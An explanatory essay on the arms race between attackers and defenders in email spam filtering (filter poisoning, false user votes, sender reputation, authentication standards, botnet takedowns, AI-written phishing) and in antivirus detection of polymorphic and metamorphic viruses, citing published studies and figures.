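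The attack was tested on a filter trained on 5,000 messages, with 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages as targets. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the attack raises the spam scores of the words it includes much more than it lowers the scores of the words it omits.

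### Testing messages before learning from them

Nelson and colleagues' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how much damage a new message would do if the filter learned from it. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing pool, trains one filter on the 20 alone and another on the 20 plus the new message, and compares their errors on the 50. The defender does this five times with different samples and discards the new message if it caused too many extra errors on average.

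In a preliminary test with roughly 25 legitimate messages, every dictionary attack message reduced the number the filter recognized as legitimate by an average of at least 6.8. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those values caught every attack message without discarding any ordinary spam.

This protection requires five extra training runs and 250 test classifications for each new message. An office can manage that, but it is a heavy computing load for a provider that learns from millions of messages a day. Ordinary spam can also make the filter somewhat less accurate in these small trials, so a defender who lowers the threshold to catch subtler attacks will start discarding real spam that the filter needs to learn from.

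RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets a message that has not arrived yet, so its effect may not appear in tests on old mail. Nelson and colleagues left this as an open problem.

Another defense recalculated the filter's thresholds from the data, because a dictionary attack tends to raise the scores of spam and legitimate mail together. In tests, the new thresholds kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder. But even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set, the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure".

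### Attacks that cost spammers more than they gained

A spammer could also poison filters by adding ordinary words to advertisements. Stern, Mason and Shepherd tested this on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). They padded each spam message with 102 words chosen at random from the 1,000 most common English words. They then measured the filter's precision, the share of messages it labelled spam that really were spam.

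Precision fell from 84.7% to 67.1% for a filter that used every word, and from 94.5% to 84.5% for one that used only the most informative words. For the first filter, that means roughly 235 legitimate messages were wrongly marked as spam, up from roughly 87. The conditions favoured the attack because all the spam contained the extra words.

The attack also made the filters better at catching spam. They had missed 0.4% of it before and none afterwards, because the added words had become signs of spam. Stern and colleagues compare the spammers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because the attack needs all the most active spammers to take part, but any one of them would get more mail through by leaving the words out. The researchers also expected the attack to work slowly, if at all, on filters that had already learned from plenty of clean mail.

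In 2006, Graham-Cumming tried to poison a filter so that it would let spam in. Some Bayesian filters estimate how strongly a word indicates spam from the share of all spam messages that contain it. If a spammer sends many messages that each contain one meaningless, unique word, the total amount of spam grows and each real spam word appears in a smaller share of it. Graham-Cumming tested this on a filter that automatically retrained on every message, treating its own decisions as correct. The test used 6,658 legitimate and 3,417 spam messages, and he added up to 100 one-word messages for each real spam message.

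At the highest dose, the share of spam the filter caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. The attack used 341,700 one-word messages to get 101 of the 3,417 spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 per delivered message. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. A defender could stop the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's records or by not retraining on every message. After reviewing this test and earlier work, Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

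That verdict came two years before Nelson and colleagues' paper. Graham-Cumming measured how much spam got through, while Nelson and colleagues measured how much legitimate mail was lost. Making a filter lose legitimate mail took far fewer messages, but a spammer profits from this only if the victim gives up on the filter.

Some filters were much easier to poison because of how they counted words. POPFile, Graham-Cumming's own filter, counted every repetition of a word within a message. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) showed that spam could get past it by repeating one common word many times. When the user corrected the mistake, as POPFile's makers recommended, the filter learned that the word was a strong sign of spam. After three corrections, it rejected a legitimate message that it had previously accepted. Limiting how often a word could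 count in one message would prevent this.

Spammers seem to have rarely used attacks that raise false positives. Mason, who worked on the 2004 study, wrote in 2008 that he had not seen spammers use its method.

### Voting spam into the inbox

Spammers did attack the labels that filters learn from. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues warned in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009) that anyone could open accounts at a service such as Yahoo! Mail or Gmail and use them to train its filter to accept their messages. Spammers can falsely report a message as "not spam" without filling it with strange words or making it enormous. The false report also benefits the spammer who makes it, unlike adding common words to every advertisement.

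Taylor and colleagues observed that many people rarely check their spam folders, so few report legitimate mail that has ended up there. If a spammer's accounts regularly mark the spammer's own messages as "not spam", they may therefore cast most of the "not spam" votes those messages receive, even if they are a tiny share of the provider's users.

Microsoft alleged that Boris Mizhen and others poisoned Hotmail's filter data by opening millions of accounts and hiring people to mark their spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, the complaint said the accounts were used to move up to 200,000 messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate then allegedly contacted Microsoft and cited the resulting statistics as proof that people wanted the mail.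 Microsoft said it believed this and unblocked the messages, so the false votes may have misled its staff as well as its software.

Other spammers used real people's accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, examined four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found bots using compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes delayed the provider's blocking of the spammers' computers, so they could keep sending for longer. The researchers grouped accounts by voting behaviour and identified 1.1 million as potentially compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. They rated their method nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods at finding bots that send spam from compromised accounts.

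At that rate, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. If the provider only ignores votes from these accounts, the owners may never notice, but suspending the accounts would cut them off from their mail.

The attacks continued after providers knew about them. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but did not say how much spam got through as a result.

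Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or network addresses can supply. A provider can also run a newly trained filter alongside the old one on the same mail and investigate large differences. Before releasing the new filter, the provider can check that it still correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages, which an attacker's reports cannot change.

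Filters can also give more weight to users whose past reports have proved reliable, as *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposed. Attenberg and colleagues instead combined a shared filter with a personal one for each user, so that unusual labels would mainly affect the account they came from. In their tests, 20% or 40% of users labelled mail at random, and with enough memory the combined filter clearly did better than a shared filter alone. But they did not test what happens when many accounts vote the same way on one campaign, as a spammer would have them do.

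Defences that work against random labelling errors may fail against more realistic ones. *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (Sculley and Cormack, 2008) found that incorrect labels could harm or even break leading filters. The paper's modifications made filters robust to uniformly random errors, but the mistakes people actually make remained difficult to handle.

### Why poisoning did less damage in practice

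Large providers train their filters on far more mail than the laboratory experiments used. According to Attenberg and colleagues, services such as Yahoo! Mail train on many millions of messages a day. If a provider trains on 10 million a day, an attacker who wants to supply 1% of them has to get 100,000 messages into the training data daily. In the dictionary attack, each of those messages would also be hundreds of times longer than normal mail and easy to notice. Poisoning a personal filter takes far fewer messages, but the attacker has to send them to each victim separately.

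Large providers also start from a better position than many experiments assume. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) distinguishes retraining, in which the defender already has a clean filter and knows which messages are new, from initial training on a collection that may already contain attack messages. Initial training is harder to defend because the defender does not know whether an attack has occurred. A provider with years of mail and an uncorrupted older filter is usually retraining.

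A word filter, even a badly poisoned one, is only one part of a modern spam system. Google's engineers described overlapping layers that included handwritten rules and scores for each sender's past behaviour. User reports also feed some of those layers, so false reports can affect parts of the system that a dictionary attack cannot.

Laboratory studies can also give the attacker abilities that no real sender has. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) uses spam filtering as a test case because filters retrain on data that an adversary can partly control. But it lets the attacker insert combinations of feature values that no real email could have, so its results are an upper limit on the damage that real messages could do.

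The most important assumption here is about contamination, specifically how much of the relevant training data an attacker can control. It is hard to supply 1% of everything a large provider learns from, but much easier to supply most of the "not spam" votes on one's own messages, which probably explains why spammers chose that attack. Poisoning stays manageable only while providers can recognise the attacker's accounts or limit their combined influence. Capping each account's influence does little if the attacker has millions of accounts, and compromised accounts are especially hard to recognise because they may have years of honest use.

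An attacker can easily supply a small share of the training data when nobody checks who contributes. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites research on large collections of images that AI developers gather from the web. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of such a collection, or 40,000 images out of 400 million, by buying expired web domains that the collection still listed.

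Successful dictionary attacks are more likely to be publicly reported than successful focused attacks. A dictionary attack would send large amounts of legitimate mail to spam folders, and users would complain. A focused attack might hide a single bid from a client who was not expecting it, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

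## Spam filtering by large mail providers

A personal filter learns from one mailbox. It has a single copy of each spam message and classifies it mainly by its contents, most of which the sender controls. A provider with hundreds of millions of users sees the same campaign arrive in many mailboxes from the same computers and receives complaints from some of the recipients. By the mid-2000s, large providers were using this information to judge the sender as well as the message.

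### What a provider can see

Google's filters relied heavily on sender reputation, a score for each source of mail based on its past behaviour. Taylor and colleagues explained in 2007 that a source could be the sending computer's IP address or a domain such as example.com. Google counted how much spam and legitimate mail came from each source, using its own filters' decisions and its users' reports. Scores could change very quickly, and mail from a source with a very low score went straight to the spam folder regardless of its content.

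Reputation makes evasion harder, because a spammer can easily reword a message but needs a new address or domain to escape a bad score. The method still depends partly on the content filters, because spam that gets past them counts in the sender's favour until users report it.

Blacklists, shared lists of addresses known to send spam, were an older and cruder version of the same idea. Heckerman and two co-authors, who had worked on Microsoft's filters and on public filter trials, described how spammers got around them. Most blacklists were updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was blocked, then switched to another. Others rented botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. One operator charged $3 per computer per month. Blacklists also blocked legitimate mail when an honest sender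 inherited a listed address or shared one with a spammer.

Researchers who infiltrated Storm, a large botnet, in 2008 checked 40,864 of its computers against a widely used blacklist, and 81% appeared on it at some point. About three-quarters of the listed computers were on the blacklist before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half.

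Providers also had far more training data than a personal filter. Google built a learning system that could handle huge numbers of features and set a weight for each one. Microsoft replaced naive Bayes with methods that adjust all the word weights together, which could halve the spam that got through. Microsoft could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour.

User reports are misleading training data because people report only the mistakes they notice. If a new spam campaign reaches 1,000 inboxes and 300 recipients report it, a filter retrained on all 1,000 copies would count the other 700 as legitimate and learn that the campaign is mostly legitimate. Google used several rules of thumb to avoid training on unreported spam. Labels from Hotmail's volunteers, more than 100,000 a day, were less prone to this problem because Microsoft asked each volunteer to label a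 particular message.

Another layer compared incoming mail with known spam, such as messages sent to trap addresses that should receive no legitimate mail. This stopped spammers from sending hundreds of millions of people the same message once they found one that got past the learned filter. They had to vary each copy, and every variation also had to get past that filter.

Google kept its filter's scores secret. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting the spam folder by score to encourage users to look for legitimate mail filtered by mistake. But spammers regularly tested messages on their own accounts, and the order would have shown them which versions came closest to passing. Lowd and Meek's attacks worked by learning only whether each message passed, so secrecy slows such testing but doesn't prevent it, and it makes the spam folder less useful to honest users.

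### Proving where a message came from

Email was designed without any check on the sender's address, so a spammer could put a bank's address in the "From" line and exploit the bank's reputation. Three standards now let a receiving server check a message against information that the domain's owner has published.

| Standard | What the server checks | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | Whether the sending computer is on the domain's published list | The domain's owner authorised that computer to send its mail |
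| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | A cryptographic signature, using the domain's published key | Someone with the domain's private key signed the message, and the signed parts are unchanged |
| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) | Whether the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | The message has authorisation from the domain that the reader sees |

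DMARC requires the domain in the "From" line to match a domain verified by SPF or DKIM, which neither requires on its own. SPF checks a return address that most readers never see, so without DMARC a fraudster can pass it with their own domain while showing a bank's address in the "From" line. DMARC also lets the bank ask other providers to reject or quarantine messages that fail.

None of these standards proves that a sender is honest. A fraudster can register a domain that looks like the bank's and set up all three correctly. When Microsoft released SenderID, a standard similar to SPF, in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did.

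Authentication still helps, because it ties a reputation to a domain. Many people tell their filters to accept all mail from a trusted address, such as the one a shop uses for receipts, and spammers used to exploit this by forging such addresses. With authentication, a filter can tell the shop's real mail from forgeries. A spammer's new domain may pass the checks, but it has no good reputation.

Spammers responded by sending from free services such as Gmail, whose mail is authenticated and comes from a reputable domain. They used software to open thousands of accounts and got people to solve the CAPTCHAs. Providers therefore had to filter outgoing mail too. Taylor and colleagues found this harder than filtering incoming mail, because the sending provider does not always learn whether a message was spam.

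The standards also cause some legitimate mail to fail authentication. SPF often fails when a server forwards a message, and a discussion list can break a DKIM signature by adding a footer. In April 2014, Yahoo told other providers to reject mail with a Yahoo sender address if it failed DMARC, and many of its users' messages to discussion lists began to bounce.

For years, senders could choose whether to authenticate their mail. Google then began to require some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses, and the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. *Email Deliverability* (Morby, 2026) recounts that Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules in October 2023 for anyone who sends their users more than 5,000 messages a day. From February 2024, these bulk senders had to use all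 three authentication standards, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com in May 2025, and Gmail began rejecting more non-compliant mail that November.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's finding that 50% more bulk senders had started following best practice. Gmail users also received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%, which implies a fall from about 408 billion to 143 billion. According to AutoSPF, a company that sells authentication tools, Google presented these figures in October 2024, so they cannot cover the whole year.

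A fall in unauthenticated mail also does not necessarily mean a fall in spam, since a spammer who sets up authentication correctly drops out of the count while sending as much as before. The limit on complaints affects spam more directly, because a sender cannot meet it just by changing technical settings.

### How little a spam message earns

Reputation and matching work best against senders who need large volumes, and spammers who advertise products need enormous volumes. To measure how much spam they need, the researchers who infiltrated Storm ran eight of the relay computers that passed the spammers' instructions to infected machines. They changed some of the instructions to make the spam link to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Their copy of an online pharmacy took no payment details, so they counted each visit to its purchase page as a sale.

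Over 26 days, nearly 350 million pharmacy messages led to 28 sales, or about one for every 12 million messages. The average purchase was close to $100, so total revenue would have been $2,731.88. The researchers estimated they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet's activity, which would put Storm's pharmacy revenue at roughly $3.5 million a year. About half of that would probably have gone to the pharmacy business.

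Spammers for hire charged about $80 per million messages at the time. At that price, the mailing would have cost about ten times what it brought in. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners were sending the advertisements for themselves, and thought the profit margin might be small enough for new defences to hurt them.

The sales rate alone doesn't measure the effect of filters, because many messages never reached a mail server and most people ignore spam that reaches them. In the researchers' test accounts, the popular web mail services all filtered the campaigns very well. The researchers warned against applying their sales rate to other campaigns.

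Deception worked much better than advertising for the Storm botnet. Two other campaigns tried to trick people into installing its software, one with fake electronic postcards and the other with an April Fool's theme. They targeted about 122 million addresses, and 541 computers ran the harmless program that the researchers had substituted for the botnet's software. That is about one computer per 226,000 addresses, more than 50 times the rate of pharmacy sales.

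### Shutting down botnets

A few botnets sent much of the world's spam, which made them an obvious target. On 11 November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers used its servers to control several botnets. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75% of the spam sent each day to those botnets.

Estimates of the resulting fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blocklists, saw delivery attempts fall by about 60%. It suggested that the lower estimates came from networks that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it.

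Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found a similar pattern at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. After McColo was shut down, spam fell sharply, but the amount stopped by a blacklist fell even more. The shutdown had disproportionately removed the spam that was easiest to block, so people with good filters may have noticed little difference. Global spam volume returned to its earlier level within about four months.

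A later shutdown had a longer effect. In March 2011, a team led by Microsoft disabled the Rustock botnet. eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) reported Symantec's estimate that daily spam fell from 52 billion messages to 33 billion within a week, although other botnets were already filling the gap. CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012) reported that another security company, Commtouch, put the volume at about 150 billion a day before the shutdown and 94 billion in early 2012, with no sign of recovery.

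The two companies' starting figures differ almost threefold, so the trend in each series is more reliable than the totals. The Rustock shutdown may not fully explain the lasting fall, because the businesses that paid for spam also began to lose their bank accounts in 2011.

### Cutting off the payments

Spammers usually earned commissions by advertising for separate businesses, which supplied the goods and took the payments. Researchers who bought from these businesses found that three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study, and that one of them, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%.

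*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains why bank accounts were a better target than websites. A seller could replace a blocked domain within minutes for a few dollars, but a new bank account might take weeks to arrange. Banks also commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller whose account closed could lose that money, which in many cases might exceed $1 million.

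In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on high-risk sellers. Companies whose products were being counterfeited made test purchases, identified the bank that handled each payment and complained through the card networks. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programmes for two years and recorded what happened after an account stopped being used.

| Result of the next purchase | Accounts without complaints (185) | Accounts with complaints (48) |
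|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced a seller to change banks but did not put it out of business. Counterfeit software was the exception, because the complaints covered every programme and continued when a programme moved to new accounts. After complaints about 16 software accounts, no further purchase succeeded in 6 cases, compared with 4 of 32 cases for pharmacies. A participant in an underground forum wrote that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed.

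The surviving pharmacies tried to detect the undercover buyers. They phoned new customers, asked for scans of identity documents or prescriptions, and refused cards from certain banks. Genuine customers objected to these checks, so the sellers now had a false-positive problem too. After one programme began asking for photo identification, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were being completed.

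### Spam written by language models

Language models let spammers cheaply produce fluent messages in many variations. The email security company Barracuda worked with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago to measure how many spammers were using them. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports the results, based on hundreds of thousands of unwanted emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025.

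Nobody could be certain whether a person or a machine had written each of these emails, so the researchers assumed that people had written the ones sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If an AI-text detector flagged one of those, they counted it as a false positive, which let them measure each detector's false positive rate and adjust its threshold. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with language models.

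All three detectors showed a steady rise in email written by language models after ChatGPT's release. The most precise one gave an estimate of at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise by April 2025. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as someone the victim deals with at work, such as an executive or supplier, and usually asks for a payment.

The calibration depends on human-written spam having changed little since 2022. If people have started to write more like language models, the detectors will now flag more human writing than they did in the older mail, and the estimates will be too high. Missed AI-written emails would make the estimates too low.

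The emails flagged as AI-written were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message. Attackers seemed to be using language models to improve their English and try different wordings, without changing the underlying fraud. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) that the better writing makes spam harder to detect.

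The study cannot show whether that is true, because it included only emails that Barracuda had already detected, and even a large advantage in evasion would barely show up in those. If attackers sent equal numbers of human-written and AI-written emails, and a filter caught 99% of the human-written ones and 98% of the AI-written ones, AI would account for just under half of the detected emails but two-thirds of those that got through.

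Other estimates are much higher. *SoK* (2025), a review of phishing with language models, cites an estimate from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, that 82% of phishing emails involve AI. Phishing is a broader category than business email compromise, and the two companies may also count AI use differently.

By January 2026, one in three emails was malicious or unwanted, according to Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026), which analysed more than 3.1 billion messages. Attackers were also still using the good-word attack. Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden, harmless text, according to OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026). The attackers used language models to scale up these campaigns.

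Automatic rewording also weakens defences that look for repeated material. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that security teams face thousands of warning signs that never appear twice, which makes blocklists less useful. Rewording does not hide the sender's address or domain, but if an attacker sends only a few messages from each, a reputation system has little data to judge them by.

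### Less spam, but costly fraud

Large providers can make a good case that they have beaten ordinary bulk spam. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and in 2023 it said that it was blocking nearly 15 billion messages a day. If the rate were exactly 99.9%, about 15 million unwanted messages would still reach users each day.

This is Google's own figure, and outsiders cannot check it. Even a provider learns about missed spam only if its systems later recognise it or someone reports it. High scores in research are no more reassuring. Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) note that earlier work on detecting malicious email reported near-perfect accuracy, yet the problem remains unsolved in practice.

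Lost legitimate mail is even harder to count. Google said in 2015 that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. For someone who receives 20 wanted messages a day, that would be fewer than four a year. Users rarely checked their spam folders, which Taylor and colleagues took as evidence that Gmail made few such mistakes. But users who don't check the folder can't report the mail they lose there, so the true error rate could be higher.

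Mail providers can differ widely in how they handle unusual messages. In one test, Teesside University researchers sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo accounts. Gmail let 86% through, Outlook 96% and Yahoo 10%. The test was too small to measure the services' general accuracy, and so few messages create little of the volume or complaint history that providers normally use.

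InboxAlly's *What are the 2024 Gmail and Yahoo bulk sender requirements?* says that Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo together handle most consumer and business email. That gives them the data to recognise spam campaigns quickly and enough power to make senders adopt new standards. But a business wrongly blocked by one of them may lose contact with a large share of its customers. Small organisations that run their own mail servers have less history with the providers and less influence over the rules.

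Fraud that needs only a few messages is the strongest evidence that spam filters have not won in general. US victims reported losing almost $3.05 billion to business email compromise in 2025, mostly through wire transfers, according to CyberScoop's account of the FBI's annual report. Only investment fraud cost more, at $8.6 billion, according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. The email fraud losses were more than 800 times Storm's estimated annual pharmacy revenue.

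A fraudster can send one polite message to one accountant from a correctly authenticated new domain or a supplier's compromised account. The message may contain no link or attachment. The provider then has no campaign to recognise, and if the message comes from the supplier's account, the supplier's good reputation helps the fraudster. Help Net Security reports that attacks relying on simple conversation made up 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025.

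Language models could make these frauds cheaper to personalise. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested this on 7,700 people, using a system that searched the web for information about each person and wrote a tailored email. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The difference was about the same whether a person or a language model had written the generic email, so the personal details mattered more than the quality of the prose.

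That advantage is hard to see in national losses so far. The FBI already counted about $2.7 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2022, before language models were widely available. Its 2025 report included a section on AI for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Victims often cannot tell whether a fraudster used AI.

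Companies can stop many payment frauds after the email arrives, for example by phoning a supplier on a known number before accepting new bank details. Their staff then have to make these checks for genuine requests too.

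## Self-changing viruses and signature scanners

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The earliest viruses made identical copies, so antivirus companies could recognise them without working out what a program would do. Nachenberg (1997), a researcher at the antivirus company Symantec, describes the method in *Computer Virus–Antivirus Coevolution*. An analyst took apart a captured virus and chose a signature, a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of it and, ideally, in no other program. The scanner then searched the files on a customer's computer for every known signature.

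Searching whole files was slow on the computers of the time. Most viruses attached themselves to the start or end of a program and were under 4 kilobytes long, so researchers made their scanners read less than 8 kilobytes of each file. Later scanners followed a program's first instructions where they led and searched only there.

A signature that requires an exact match is easy to evade. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagined a virus that marks each infected program with the line "1234567", and a guard that blocks any program starting with that line. If the attacker changes the mark to "123456", the guard no longer blocks the virus. Real instructions are nearly as easy to change, because a programmer can usually write the same step in several ways. For example, a program can set a number to zero by subtracting it from itself or by using a different operation, and the two versions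 consist of different bytes. A signature that ignores some bytes can still match after small changes, but it will also match more harmless programs. Otherwise, the defender must get a copy of each new version and write a signature for it.

### Code that changes itself

Virus writers soon automated the changes. Cascade, a DOS virus of the late 1980s, encrypted its main body, and viruses of this type usually chose a new key for each copy. A computer cannot run encrypted instructions, so the virus carried a short unencrypted routine, the decryptor, which restored the body when the program started. The decryptor was the same in every copy and usually contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, enough for a signature. Such short signatures sometimes matched harmless programs, so Symantec's scanner checked each match by trying simple decryption methods on the rest of the file.

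Polymorphic viruses write a new decryptor for each copy. The first known example, 1260, appeared in 1990 and mixed useless instructions among the working ones. In the first few such viruses, the longest usable signature was two bytes, according to *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, a history of early antivirus work. There are only 65,536 possible two-byte sequences, so a program of several hundred kilobytes would almost certainly contain any given one by chance. Scanner makers had to write a separate test for each virus to decide whether a piece of code could be one of its decryptors. Some could not, because they had relied on signatures extracted by others.

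A Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger then released the Mutation Engine, a module that made other people's viruses polymorphic. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian \`Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reported in 1992 that the engine came with instructions and a technical support number that nobody answered. According to *1992 Michelangelo*, from the same history, the better antivirus companies quickly shipped a detector that found 90% to 99% of infected files, then one that found them all.

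A scanner that catches 90% of infected files could still be nearly useless against a virus that keeps spreading. Ször and Ferrie, in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, recall tests in which scanners missed as many as 10% of files infected with the engine's viruses. Suppose the owner restores every infected file the scanner finds, and the virus then infects all the clean files again. Each time, a tenth of the newly infected files get a form the scanner misses, so they stay infected. After 22 rounds, about 90% of the files would carry the virus and the scanner would report none of them.

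Metamorphic viruses rewrite their whole body and need no decryptor. A virus with many possible forms is not necessarily hard to detect. Ghost, found in May 2000, could arrange its ten subroutines in 3,628,800 orders, but a scanner could still search for the code inside each subroutine. Zmist, released in 2001, was far harder to detect. It took a program apart, placed its own instructions among the program's and rebuilt the file so that the program still worked.

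Simile followed in March 2002. Perriot, Ferrie and Ször (2002) found in *Striking Similarities* that about 90% of the virus's 14,000 lines of code served only to change its appearance. Simile removed the useless instructions that earlier generations had added, rearranged the remaining code and added new useless instructions, so a copy could be shorter or longer than its parent.

| Type | Example | What changes between copies | What stays the same |
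|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Cascade (late 1980s) | The encrypted body | The decryptor |
| Polymorphic | 1260 (1990) | The encrypted body and the decryptor | The body after decryption |
| Metamorphic | Simile (2002) | The whole program | What the program does |

### Why no program can detect every virus

A better scanner can detect each of these viruses, but no scanner can detect every possible virus. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect others by modifying them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". A virus need not be harmful under this definition, and Cohen's examples include a useful one that asks permission and then compresses the programs it infects.

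A perfect detector, D, would examine any program, always finish, and answer "virus" exactly when the program was one. Cohen showed that D cannot exist:

1. Suppose that somebody has written D.
2. A programmer can then write a program P that includes D and uses it to examine P itself.
3. If D answers "virus", P stops without infecting anything, so it is not a virus.
4. If D answers "not a virus", P infects another program, so it is one.

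D is wrong about P in both cases. The argument works for any detector that anyone could propose, since each has its own P.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives a proof that does not need a program like P, which may look like a trick because it has to contain the detector it defeats. For any program Q, one can build a new program that runs Q on temporary copies of files, so that Q cannot infect anything, and then infects a real file. The new program is a virus exactly when Q finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. Similar arguments apply to detecting other behaviour, such as stealing passwords.

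The theorem rules out a detector that always gives an answer and is right about every possible program. It allows a detector with no false positives, since one that never raises an alarm has none, and it allows one with no false negatives. It also allows a detector that is right about every program anyone has written. The proof assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack, but this makes little practical difference. In principle, a tester could simulate a real computer until it finished or returned to an earlier state, but even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

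Cohen had proved that every detector gets at least one virus wrong, but he also observed that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, as the guard did with "1234567". *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) proves that there is an exception, a self-changing virus that every detector gets wrong, even when the defender has a copy and understands it completely.

Chess and White's "An Undetectable Computer Virus" counts all the forms that a virus can turn into, and back from, as one virus. It describes a virus that runs a subroutine to decide whether to spread, and that replaces this subroutine with a random program in each new copy. For any detector C, one possible version of the virus uses C as the subroutine. That version stops if C calls it infected and spreads if C calls it clean, so C is wrong about it. The result holds even if the detector is also allowed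 to flag programs infected with other viruses.

Chess and White thought this mattered little to users. Their virus would hardly spread, because most random subroutines would not work. The unavoidable error could also be a false alarm about a program almost identical to a virus, and no customer would mind that. They described acceptable detection as catching every working form of a virus while wrongly flagging very few of the innocent programs that people actually have. No theorem rules this out, and scanner makers were trying to achieve it.

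### Running the suspect program

A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything, so in the mid-1990s several companies added an emulator to their scanners, a simulated computer in which a suspect program could run without touching the real one. The scanner periodically searched the simulated memory for signatures. Every copy of the virus eventually exposed the same body there, however elaborate its decryptor.

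This shifted the balance of effort in the defenders' favour. Nachenberg estimated that writing an elaborate mutation engine took weeks or months, while a researcher with an emulator could add detection for it in minutes or hours. Ször and Ferrie, also at Symantec, made a similar estimate in 2001 and added that many polymorphic viruses had too many bugs to spread.

The scanner still needed a rule for when to stop running a program. Most programs are clean, so it could not run each one until a virus appeared. Nachenberg thought five minutes per program would expose almost all polymorphic viruses, but on a computer with 1,000 programs a scan would take three and a half days. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast but would miss viruses that began with useless instructions.

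Virus writers exploited this limit with long, pointless calculations. They also used instructions that emulators reproduced badly, or made their viruses inactive under certain conditions. Ször and Ferrie give the example of a virus that copies itself only from Monday to Friday, which would appear harmless in a test on a Sunday. Some copies of Simile used the processor's clock to decide at random whether to run. Inactivity also limited a virus's spread, because a virus that does nothing on Sundays infects no real computers on those days.

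Metamorphic viruses were harder to detect because they never exposed a fixed body. Scanner makers could still use an emulator to look for a characteristic series of requests to the operating system. *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* proposes detecting Zmist and Simile by simplifying a program with methods from compiler design, such as deleting instructions that have no effect, before trying to match it. In December 2004, Virus Bulletin (2004) still judged that viruses had so far held the advantage over scanners.

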